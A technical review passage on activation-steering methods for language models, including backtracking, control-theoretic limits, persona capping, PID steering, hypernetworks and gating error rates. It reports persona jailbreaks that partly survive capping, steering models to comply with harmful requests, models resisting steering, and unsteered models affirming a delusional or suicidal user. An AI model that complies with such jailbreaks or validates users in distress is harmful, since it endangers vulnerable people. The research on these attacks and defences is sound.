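Steering the next token is too late if the model has already made a mistake, such as naming Paris as the capital of the United States. FASB, the method proposed in *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025), therefore backtracks. Unlike the schedules above, it uses a detector. After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability p that the answer has departed from the wanted behaviour. If p exceeds a threshold, usually 0.4 or 0.5, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and generates them again with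 steering. The strength is α · p, and steering continues for the rest of the answer.

FASB was tested on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B. Its score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.5 |
| Constant steering on every answer | 76.1 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB without backtracking | 62.1 |
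| FASB with constant strength | 82.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |

Backtracking accounts for most of the success. Without it, the score fell below that of the unsteered model. Cheng and colleagues explain that steering after the mistake comes too late, but that would only explain why the score didn't improve, not why it fell. Starting strong steering in the middle of an answer may also make the rest of the answer worse.

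Adapting the strength lowered the score slightly but raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test from 43.0% to 48.7%. FASB increased the share of truthful answers from 67% to 94% but reduced the share of informative ones from nearly 100% to 86%.

The score dropped sharply at a threshold of 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suggest that FASB was intervening too much, but a higher threshold makes it intervene less often, so missed errors seem a more likely cause.

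Each correction requires computing only ten extra tokens. But a chatbot that shows its text as it writes would have to hold back the last ten tokens or delete words the user has already seen.

### Does more strength mean more of the same behaviour?

All these schedules assume that a larger α gives more of the intended behaviour and a smaller α gives less. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed this assumption in a simplified model that turns the hidden state directly into token scores and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Steering with a difference of means then changes the probability of each word z from p₀(z) to

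p_α(z) = p₀(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p₀(y) · e^(αM(y))

where the sum runs over all words y. M(z) is the word's average log-probability in contexts with the concept, minus the average in contexts without it. The rate of change is

d ln p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − (average of M under p_α)

As α grows, the average of M rises, because probability moves to words with a high M. A word therefore gains probability only until the average overtakes its own M. In this example, the concept is joy:

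| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 2 | 5% | 24% | 54% | 91% |
| happy | 1 | 25% | 44% | 37% | 8% |
| fine | 0 | 40% | 26% | 8% | under 1% |
| sad | −1 | 30% | 7% | 1% | under 1% |

As the steering strength increases, the combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 30% to over 99%, so the output becomes more joyful. But the probability of "happy" peaks and then falls, until the other joyful word has almost all of the probability.

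In this model, steering also makes ordinary text less predictable, by an amount that grows with α² when α is small. Some loss of predictability follows almost directly from the assumptions, since nothing can improve a model that has already learned the probabilities perfectly. The quadratic growth is a more useful result, because it means that a small push reduces predictability very little.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found similar patterns in eleven real models. A concept usually became more common along an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α increased, although punctuation marks sometimes dominated instead. Real models also rescale their hidden states, so at very large strengths the steering vector outweighs everything else and the next word no longer depends on the prompt. At α = 200, models steered towards "evil" tended to predict words such as "horrifying" and "murderous".

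Stronger steering can also have side effects, such as longer replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering towards compassion with a fixed coefficient lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the coefficient reached 4. Steering towards honesty left the length roughly unchanged.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a more extreme counterexample. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength. A mild form of this appears in the joy example, where the most likely word changes from "fine" to "happy" to "ecstatic" as α grows. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

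One objection is that Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference-of-means vector is computed from real examples. He replies that averages of hidden states are no more natural, and that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better. His experiments show that such strange vectors exist, but they don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

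The risk is greatest for methods that use intermediate strengths. A gate that opens halfway applies the vector at half strength, on the assumption that this produces a weaker version of the same behaviour. A declining schedule passes through every strength between its maximum and zero. Testing only at full strength would miss any different behaviour at these intermediate strengths.

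## Steering as feedback control: limits, minimum corrections and controllers

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns up the heating if the room is too cold. Control engineers call the difference between the target and the measured value the error, and the controller's response the correction. In steering, the measured value is a number computed from the hidden state, such as a probe's score, and the correction is a change to the hidden state.

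Steering is closed-loop if the controller keeps measuring while the model runs and adjusts the correction based on what it measures. An always-on vector is open-loop because it applies the same push whatever the hidden state contains. DSAS measures at every token but has no target, because its gate sets the strength of the push, not where the hidden state should end up.

### The smallest correction that satisfies a limit

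Suppose a linear probe gives toxic text a high score, s(h) = w · h + b, and the operator wants the score to stay at or below a limit τ. Many changes δ to the hidden state would achieve this. The shortest one stays closest to what the model computed:

minimise |δ|² subject to w · (h + δ) + b ≤ τ

If s(h) is already within the limit, the answer is δ = 0, since no vector is shorter. Otherwise, split δ into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds length without changing the score, so the shortest δ has none and must equal t · w for some number t. Adding t · w changes the score by t|w|², and the score only has to fall to τ, which gives

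t = (τ − s(h)) / |w|²

One line covers both cases:

h′ = h − (max(0, s(h) − τ) / |w|²) · w

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and τ = 5. The hidden state (2, 1) scores 10, which is 5 too high. Since |w|² = 25, the correction is −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). The new hidden state, (1.4, 0.2), scores 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. The correction has length 1, whereas changing only the second coordinate would require lowering it by 1.25. The hidden state (1, 0.2) scores 3.8, which is below τ, so it stays unchanged.

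The formula therefore contains a gate, which opens when the score passes τ. CAST applies its push at full strength once its threshold is crossed, but this push starts at zero and grows with the excess, so a false trigger just past the limit does little harm. However, unlike CAST and DSAS, this method uses the same direction, w, for both detection and steering, even if another direction would change the behaviour more effectively.

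### LiSeCo: a guarantee about the probe

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses this correction to control the toxicity, sentiment and language of a text. It allows a lower limit as well as an upper one. Ideally, it would minimise the total correction over all layers, but that problem has no simple formula because each layer transforms the hidden state in a complicated way. LiSeCo instead finds the smallest correction for one layer at a time, so the total may not be the smallest possible.

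The probes output probabilities, so LiSeCo converts a limit of p into a score of ln(p/(1 − p)). The best results came from an upper limit of 0.005, which is a score of −5.29. A token with a 90% probability of toxicity scores 2.20, so LiSeCo lowers its score by 7.49. A token with a 1% probability scores −4.60, which is still above the limit, so LiSeCo lowers its score by 0.70.

LiSeCo measures and corrects each new token at every layer after the eighth, so its loop is closed at run time. It guarantees that the probe's score at that layer lies within the limits after the correction. This follows from the formula, and the measured scores on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B confirmed it.

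The guarantee would extend to the generated text only if the probe were right at every point the hidden state can reach, as Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge. In their tests, stricter limits led to fewer toxic or negative continuations, but some remained at the strictest settings even though the probes scored every steered layer as safe.

The gap widened on unfamiliar text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained probes on English and Spanish sentences, then used them to make the models continue English text in Spanish. On text like the training data, a separate classifier gave Gemma's continuations an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. This average fell to 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on parliamentary speeches and 0.29 on computer code. The lowest averages for Llama and Mistral, also on code, were 0.89 and 0.93. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead, perhaps because a probe trained only on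 English and Spanish does not learn to distinguish Spanish from related languages. The probe's readings would not reveal this failure, because the correction brings them within the limit on any text.

LiSeCo also worked less well once a text already had the unwanted property. Gemma, for instance, needed several tokens to switch out of English.

### MERA: a limit on predicted mistakes

In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) apply the same correction to wrong answers. They define the error on a question as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A linear probe at each layer predicts this error from the hidden state. If the prediction exceeds a limit α, their method, MERA, moves the hidden state until the prediction equals α.

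Anyone reimplementing MERA should use the paper's longer formula, because the compact version has a maximum where it needs a minimum. Its term max(0, (α − w · h)/|w|²) is positive only when the predicted error is already below the limit, and steering would then raise that error.

MERA chooses α by trying ten values on labelled calibration questions. A value qualifies only if it improves accuracy by more than

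margin = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of values tried, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and 250 questions, the margin is 0.123, so a gain of 12 percentage points would not qualify. If no value does, MERA leaves the model unsteered on the whole task.

This adds a second guarantee, about real answers, that with probability 1 − δ steering improves average accuracy on new questions from the same source as the calibration questions. The guarantee does not cover any single answer or any other task. The published margin also looks too small. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, but it uses the version for quantities between 0 and 1. Steering can change the result on one question by −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide, so the margin should be about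 twice as large.

Hedström and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks, reading each answer in two ways. Of the 60 comparisons, MERA improved accuracy in 24 and left it unchanged in 34, presumably because no limit had qualified in most of them. It lowered accuracy by about 1% in the other two, both with the same model and task. The largest gain, on detecting spam text messages, was 87% of the possible improvement. On multiple-choice exam questions, MERA rarely changed anything. Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task could impair others, but they did not test this.

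Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested MERA on toxicity. It gave better trade-off curves than always-on ITI, and on Gemma 2 2B it was comparable to ITI with a DSAS gate. In the other settings it did worse than every DSAS combination, especially on the two Qwen models. This may be partly because DSAS can push a toxic token well past the boundary, while MERA stops at the limit.

### Activation capping: a floor under the assistant persona

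LiSeCo and MERA each target a particular fault. Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), keeps a model close to its default character, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be.

To find a direction for this character, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. They ran Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in every role, with five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the hidden states over the answers in each role, leaving out those in which a judge model found that the role had not taken hold. They also collected answers in the default character. The Assistant Axis at each layer is then a difference of means:

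v = (mean of h in default answers) − (mean of the role averages)

A principal component analysis of the roles supports the choice. Its leading component runs from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and its cosine similarity to v is above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. The roles therefore seem to differ mainly in how closely they resemble the assistant.

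Models can drift along this axis without any attack. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Their position depended mainly on the user's latest message.

Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit. With v scaled to length one, the update is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · v) · v

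This is the minimum correction again, with a difference of means instead of a trained probe. If τ is 15, the method adds 3v to a hidden state with a projection of 12 and leaves one with a projection of 20 unchanged. It checks the projection at every token, so this loop is also closed at run time.

To set τ, Lu and colleagues took the projections of 912,000 role-playing and default answers and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best trade-off, and they note that the average default answer lies at about the same point. But the axis points towards the default character, so the default average should be near the top of the distribution. They may have counted percentiles from the assistant end, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. If the floor is at the default average, roughly half of ordinary answers start below it. Capping therefore corrects ordinary answers often, and limits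 its effect on them mainly by keeping the corrections small.

Capping a single layer was not enough. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The capping results do not include Gemma. On 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These attacks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without steering, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with capping. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor on the same tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

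They also replayed a few long conversations with capping on. In one, unsteered Qwen wrote to a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but the capped model hedged. In another, unsteered Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped model treated the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

The axis measures distance from the assistant, which is only loosely related to harm. The angel and demon roles move Qwen about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A floor treats the two alike. It would also act when a novelist asks for a rougher, more ironic voice, because Lu and colleagues found that this kind of request causes drift. Their four benchmarks do not test whether capping makes such writing worse.

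The floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages on Qwen 3 32B. If a language's default state lies below the English floor, capping steers ordinary answers in that language even when the model has not drifted. If the default lies far above the floor, the model can drift a long way before capping has any effect.

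### PID steering: errors that accumulate over layers

The minimum correction uses only the current reading. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a widely used industrial design that also takes past readings into account, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. They let the layers of the model play the part of time. The error at layer k is the gap between two averages over training prompts:

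r(k) = (mean of h over target prompts) − (mean of h over source prompts)

and the steering vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · (r(1) + … + r(k − 1)) + K_d · (r(k) − r(k − 1))

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d are called gains. The proportional term responds to the current gap, the integral term to the sum of earlier gaps, and the derivative term to the change in the gap since the previous layer. Ordinary difference-of-means steering uses only the proportional term.

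In the version of PID steering that they tested on toxicity, Nguyen and colleagues compute the vectors one layer at a time, with the earlier layers already steered, so each gap reflects the corrections before it. The same fixed vectors are then applied to every input, so the feedback loop is closed only while the vectors are computed. PID steering has no gate, so a harmless input is also steered at full strength.

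In a toy model with one coordinate, the gap starts at 4. Each layer passes on whatever gap remains after steering and adds 1. The gains are K_p = 0.8, K_i = 0.4 and K_d = 0.2, with no derivative term at the first layer. All three controllers begin with a push of 0.8 · 4 = 3.2, which leaves a gap of 4 − 3.2 + 1 = 1.8 at layer 2. There, the terms are

proportional: 0.8 · 1.8 = 1.44

integral: 0.4 · 4 = 1.60

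derivative: 0.2 · (1.8 − 4) = −0.44

so the full controller pushes by 2.60.

| | Proportional only | With integral | With integral and derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at layer 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Push | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Gap at layer 2 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Push | 1.44 | 3.04 | 2.60 |
| Gap at layer 3 | 1.36 | −0.24 | 0.20 |
| Push | 1.09 | 2.13 | 2.16 |
| Gap after layer 3 | 1.27 | −1.37 | −0.96 |

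With more layers, the proportional controller settles at a gap of 1.25, because its push shrinks with the gap until it just cancels what each new layer adds. Adding the integral term eventually brings the gap to zero, but the gap first overshoots to −1.50. Adding the derivative term as well reduces the overshoot to −1.36. After only three layers, though, the gap is no closer to zero with the integral term than with the proportional controller alone.

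Nguyen and colleagues compared PID on toxicity with Mean-AcT, a proportional method that also computes its vectors layer by layer. The toxicity figures are percentages of toxic continuations, with the spread over ten runs.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Proportional | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity | 4.17 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.51 ± 0.21 |
| | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 |
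| | MMLU | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Toxicity | 5.80 | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 0.72 ± 0.49 |
| | Perplexity on Wikipedia | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
| | MMLU | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

PID had the lowest toxicity on both models, but its lead over the proportional method was small compared with the spread. On Gemma, it also raised perplexity and lowered accuracy slightly more. The integral term usually makes the push larger at later layers, so stronger steering may explain part of the lead. In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues steered models to comply with harmful requests. PID raised the success rate by 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points over a plain difference of means on four models, and by 5.8 points on Gemma 2 27B.

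### How far the control analogy holds

The stability proofs for PID steering rest on a simplified model. Nguyen and colleagues treat each layer as a linear map for small differences between hidden states and put everything else into a disturbance term. They show that the average gap stays bounded, for a bounded disturbance, if

q + M · K_i < 1

Here M is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a small difference, and q is the same limit after the proportional correction. The toy model meets this condition, with 0.2 + 1 · 0.4 = 0.6. A real model would have to meet it at every layer, and even then the proof covers only the average gap, not the gap for any particular prompt. The gap also needs many layers to settle. One of the demonstrations by Nguyen and colleagues uses an untrained model with 150 layers, several times as many as the models in their toxicity tests.

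LiSeCo, MERA and capping do measure at run time, but they directly change the number they measure, which is closer to warming a thermometer by hand than to heating the room. The reading after the correction is on target by construction, so it can't show whether the behaviour changed.

A measurement at a layer the correction doesn't directly change is more informative. Lu and colleagues tracked their conversations at the middle layer, well before the layers they capped. Capping a late layer can affect an earlier one only through the words the model goes on to write. They report that capping prevented the drop in projection that otherwise followed a jailbreak. If they measured the capped run at the middle layer too, this is evidence that capping changed the text itself.

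Later computation can also work against a correction. In *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, steered towards an irrelevant topic, sometimes stopped partway through its answer and started again. The conference version, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gives "wait, that's not right" as a typical interruption and reports that steering was still active when the model recovered. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this. Instructing the 70B model to monitor itself raised its rate of repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and disabling 26 SAE features associated with self-correction lowered the rate by a quarter. A controller that reads only the layer it steers might not detect such a recovery, because its own correction would keep that layer's reading on target.

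## Choosing or generating a different steering vector for each input

Most of the methods described so far steer along a direction fixed in advance, and the input only determines when or how far. Even AlphaSteer's learned map reduces to a vector of variable length along one direction. A fixed direction is poorly suited to cases where the right behaviour differs between requests. For example, a model should decline to help with a burglary but might answer a question about a rash by suggesting a doctor. Methods for varying the direction range from one multiplication per coordinate to using a second language model.

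### Rescaling the current activation

The cheapest approach builds the push from the hidden state itself. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, call their version SADI. They run the model on questions followed by a right answer and by a wrong one, and average the difference between the activations at the last token. A mask m is 1 for the K components with the largest average difference and 0 elsewhere. The update is

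h′ = h + δ · (m ⊙ h)

so SADI multiplies each selected coordinate by 1 + δ and leaves the others unchanged.

AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, selects single coordinates by how consistently they separate right from wrong answers. For coordinate i, let r⁺ be the share of pairs in which its activation is higher with the right answer, and r⁻ the share in which it is lower. AUSteer keeps at most 100 coordinates in the whole model, those with the largest r⁺ or r⁻, and applies

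h′ᵢ = hᵢ + γᵢhᵢ

γᵢ = α · r⁺ if r⁺ > r⁻, and −α · r⁻ otherwise

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and both methods select the first two. The first number is higher with right answers in 90% of pairs, by 0.4 on average, and the second is lower in 80% of pairs, by 0.6 on average. With δ and α both set to 0.5, the pushes are as follows.

| Hidden state | Fixed vector, same mask | SADI | AUSteer |
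|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (0.2, −0.3, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, −0.4, 0) |
| (−1, 2, 3) | (0.2, −0.3, 0) | (−0.5, 1, 0) | (−0.45, −0.8, 0) |

SADI's two pushes are at right angles, so the direction does depend on the input. But SADI raises the second coordinate even though right answers lower it, because the mask discards the sign of the difference. AUSteer keeps that sign, yet both methods lower the first coordinate of the second input, since multiplying a negative number by more than 1 makes it more negative. Rescaling amplifies what the model was already computing, which doesn't always move it towards the right answer.

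The AUSteer update preserves the sign of each activation only when γ is above −1, although the paper describes it as sign-preserving. The best values of α in the experiments ranged from 8 to 100. At α = 8, a coordinate with r⁻ = 0.8 is multiplied by −5.4, which reverses its sign.

SADI worked best when it rescaled whole attention heads. This raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks from 64.9% to 70.1%, compared with 68.4% for a fixed difference-of-means vector. Rescaling hidden states directly was much less reliable, and lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 71.8% to 49.4%.

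Wang and colleagues also replaced each part of SADI in turn. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy in percent on two tests of everyday plausibility (COPA and StoryCloze) and one each of pronouns, sentiment and trivia.

| Task | Unsteered | Fixed push, selected heads | Rescaling, random heads | SADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 70.8 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| StoryCloze | 65.1 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 79.8 |
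| Winogrande | 50.9 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| SST2 | 88.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| TriviaQA | 41.6 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |

The SADI paper concludes that a fixed vector works less well because its direction doesn't match the meaning of the input. But rescaling random heads beat the fixed vector on all five tasks, and on Winogrande and SST2 it gave most of SADI's gain. Some of the benefit therefore comes from rescaling itself, regardless of which heads are rescaled. The fixed vector may also have been a weak baseline, because the ordinary difference-of-means vector reached 75.2% on COPA and 74.7% on StoryCloze.

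In AUSteer, the choice of coordinates matters more than the adaptation. On Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy over five tasks from 78.2% to 84.0%. A fixed adjustment to the same coordinates reached 82.1%, about two thirds of the gain, while steering random coordinates reached only 79.1%. Steering more coordinates lowered accuracy. On COPA, Llama 2 7B scored 82.8% with at most 100 steered coordinates, 73.2% with 500, and 70.8% with 1,000, which is no better than without steering.

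Neither method has a gate, and both need a separate mask and strength for each task. The operator therefore has to know in advance which task an input belongs to.

### Retrieving a vector from a bank

A bank stores material for many tasks and looks up what fits the current input. ACT and IDEEA choose among several vectors, but only for a single concept. In *Neural Procedural Memory* (NPM), Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a broader bank for agents, which are models that carry out a task by issuing one command after another. They tested NPM in four simulated environments, including a household described in text (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

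The bank stores two kinds of contrast, both taken from the agent's 16 attempts at each training task. The first compares the hidden state at the end of a successful attempt with the hidden state at the end of a failed one. The second uses only failed attempts and compares the average hidden state over useful steps with the average over bad steps, which are repeated commands and commands that the environment rejected. This second kind allows the bank to cover tasks that the agent has never completed. For a 4-billion-parameter model, each attempt takes up 45 kilobytes, regardless of its length.

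The bank holds these pairs of states, not finished vectors, and the key for each entry is the text of its task. When a new task q arrives, NPM

1. turns its text into a vector with a separate sentence-embedding model and finds the eight most similar stored tasks;
2. pools the pairs from those tasks, using the contrast within failed attempts if the retrieved successes were unusually long, and the contrast between attempts otherwise;
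3. centres the pairs and takes their first principal component as v(q);
4. adds v(q) at three layers throughout the task, at the largest strength that keeps the change in the next-word probabilities under a limit.

A principal component has no sign of its own, so an implementation also has to make sure that v(q) points from failure to success.

The next table gives average scores over the four environments. The fixed vector is the better of two that the researchers computed from the whole data set. The workflows are step-by-step instructions that the agent retrieves and reads.

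| Model | No memory | Fixed vector | NPM | Workflows | NPM and workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3 4B | 22.6 | 24.7 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.6 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

NPM beat the fixed vector on every model but did worse than written instructions, and combining the two worked best. Some of these differences come from only a few tasks. The ALFWorld percentages are all consistent with a test of 134 tasks, so NPM's lead over the fixed vector there on Qwen3 8B (56.7% against 49.3%) is about ten tasks.

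NPM also differs from the fixed vectors in how it extracts a direction and in limiting the steering strength at run time. The other fixed vector cut MiniCPM3's WebShop score from 32.2 to 13.9, which seems to be because the steering was too strong. NPM's lead may therefore not come from retrieval alone. A cleaner test would run the same procedure with eight stored tasks picked at random.

Such a test would also show how much a wrong retrieval hurts performance, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure. They varied the number of contrast pairs in the pool and broke the resulting vectors down into behaviours. The part that encouraged general exploration kept growing with the pool, while the parts for placing objects or searching cupboards in order peaked at a moderate pool size and then shrank. Irrelevant pairs thus dilute the task-specific parts of a vector. The vectors for cooling, heating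 and moving objects were similar, since all three tasks involve picking something up, but the vectors for examining an object were different. Confusing the first three would probably do little harm, but retrieving one of their vectors when the agent has to examine something could make it pursue the wrong goal. Because v(q) stays constant until the task ends, NPM can't correct such a mistake.

NPM takes up no space in the agent's context, but the agent starts no sooner than it does with written instructions. Doing the retrieval, building the vector, choosing its strength and reading the prompt took 293 milliseconds in total, compared with 294 for retrieving and reading the text.

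### Predicting a vector from the prompt

A bank can only return a mixture of what it holds. A trained network can produce a new vector for each input, and it can be small. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, trained one for LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. For each training query, they appended one text that showed the wanted behaviour and another that showed the unwanted one. The target vector is the difference between the two hidden states at the last token:

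z = h(query + wanted text) − h(query + unwanted text)

The wanted text depended on the query. For illegal or harmful activities, it treated the request as harmful, and for legal, financial and health questions, it referred the user to an expert. In deployment nobody supplies these texts, so a network g with a single hidden layer of 100 units learns to predict z from the hidden state h at the end of the query, by minimising

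average of |z − g(h)|²

The L2S method adds αg(h) to every generated token. It outperformed steering with the average of all the z vectors, both at making answers safer and at reducing invented content.

Any real lead L2S has over its baseline must come from information in the input. The prediction that minimises a squared error is the average of z given h. If h carried no information about which vector a query needs, the best network would output the overall average every time, and L2S would be the same as its baseline. But the safety experiment used only two sets of texts, so a classifier that switches between two fixed vectors might do nearly as well.

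Such a network can take inputs other than the prompt. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers, and a network with 2.4 million parameters turns those values into a single unit-length vector for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each user gets their own vector, which stays the same across prompts.

### HyperSteer: from a written request to a vector

L2S requires choosing the behaviour before training. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator describe it in words at run time. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of an intervention in another network. The hypernetwork takes as input a steering request s, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and in some versions also the user's prompt x, such as a question about sorting lists. It outputs a steering vector Δ(s, x), which HyperSteer adds at layer 20 of a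 Gemma 2 model, at every token.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the Gemma model, with a small extra network that converts its final hidden state at the last token of the request into Δ. Sun and colleagues compared three versions. The first takes only the request as input, so a given request produces the same vector for every prompt. The second takes the request followed by the prompt. The third also has attention units in each layer that attend to the steered model's layer 20 hidden states for the prompt.

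During training, the steered model stays frozen and only the hypernetwork learns. The training data pair 16,000 requests with 72 prompts each, and GPT-4o mini wrote an answer y that follows both. The hypernetwork minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, with h′ = h + Δ(s, x))

It therefore never sees a correct vector, only whether its own vector makes the wanted answer more likely.

The test was AxBench, in which GPT-4o mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for following the prompt, following the request and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. All test prompts were new, but half of the requests had appeared in training.

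| Method | 2B, seen requests | 2B, new requests | 9B, seen requests | 9B, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per request | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, request only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, request and prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, request and hidden states | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

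The best version matched prompting on requests it had seen but scored 20% lower on new ones with the 2-billion-parameter model and 14% lower with the larger one. On new requests, it still beat ReFT-r1 vectors that had each been trained for one of those requests. Its score on new requests rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training requests.

The held-out requests may not be very new. They are machine-written labels of SAE features, and because of feature splitting, many labels mean nearly the same thing. A held-out request for "references to legal terminology" could easily have a close match among the 16,000.

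HyperSteer also needs a lot of computation. The best version for the smaller Gemma has 0.998 times as many parameters as the model it steers, so the operator has to run two models. Training pays off only with many requests. Sun and colleagues measured the computation needed to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten seen requests, and fitted a curve to the cost per request, in trillions of operations:

cost = 87.7 + 1521 · e^(−0.0034c)

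where c is the number of training requests. A ReFT-r1 vector costs 666, so HyperSteer becomes cheaper at about 280 requests, and with all 16,000 it costs less than a seventh as much.

*HyperTransport* (2026) criticises the size of HyperSteer's hypernetwork as a practical limitation. Its own method steers an image generator with a simple network about a thousand times smaller than the generator.

### Adaptation or trained capacity?

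HyperSteer trains billions of parameters, while ReFT-r1 trains a few thousand per request, so HyperSteer's lead could come from capacity alone. The request-only version helps test this. On the 2B model, it was as large as the best version (which has fewer but larger layers) but scored 0.512 on seen requests, practically the same as ReFT-r1. All of the improvement on seen requests therefore came with access to the prompt. On the 9B model, the request-only version beat ReFT-r1 by 0.121, so extra capacity or shared training also helped, but access to the hidden states added another 0.340.

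A smaller test on ten requests also suggests that most of the hypernetwork's capacity goes into interpreting unfamiliar requests rather than fitting the vector to the prompt. Cutting the network from 20 layers to two lowered the score from 0.733 to 0.707 on seen requests and from 0.623 to 0.549 on new ones.

It is less clear that the gain comes from a better direction. The request-only version produces vectors of length one, and their strength is calculated separately for each request. The versions that read the prompt determine the vectors' length as well, so they can steer more strongly on some prompts than on others. Sun and colleagues also found that the best version's vectors for the same request pointed in nearly the same direction across prompts. Two further controls would separate the effects of direction and strength. Giving all the vectors for a request the same length would stop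 the strength from adapting to the prompt, and swapping vectors between prompts with the same request would stop both strength and direction from adapting.

Reading the prompt doesn't make HyperSteer robust to unfamiliar prompts either. Yang and colleagues trained it on the smaller Gemma and tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Its answers expressed the requested concept as strongly as in English, but they lost 0.72 points out of 2 for relevance to the prompt, compared with 0.34 in English, and nearly three times as much fluency. Overall, HyperSteer kept 57% of its improvement, compared with 100% for prompting and 92% for PSR in every layer. FLAS, which also uses a network to generate the intervention from a written request, kept 43%, and its answers also expressed the concept less strongly.

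HyperSteer has no gate. It could in principle learn to output a vector close to zero when a request shouldn't apply to a prompt, but Sun and colleagues left AxBench's negative examples out of the training data. Every training answer follows the request, so the hypernetwork has no examples of when not to steer.

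## How often gates err, and what that costs on ordinary tasks

Papers on gated steering usually report how often the steered model refused, or how toxic its text was. These results depend on both how well the gate detects a kind of input and what the steering does once the gate opens. If a model still answers too many harmful requests, the gate may be missing them or the steering vector may be too weak, and a better detector would fix only the first problem.

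### Separating detection from effect

Let t be the share of prompts on which the gate opens, u the refusal rate without steering and a the refusal rate with steering always on. If the gate is equally likely to open on prompts the model would have refused and on prompts it would have answered, the final refusal rate is

r = t · a + (1 − t) · u

Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful prompts without steering. A gate that opens on 80% of them, with a vector that always works, gives a final rate of 90%. A gate that opens on all of them, with a vector that works on 90%, gives the same rate. Solving for t separates the two cases:

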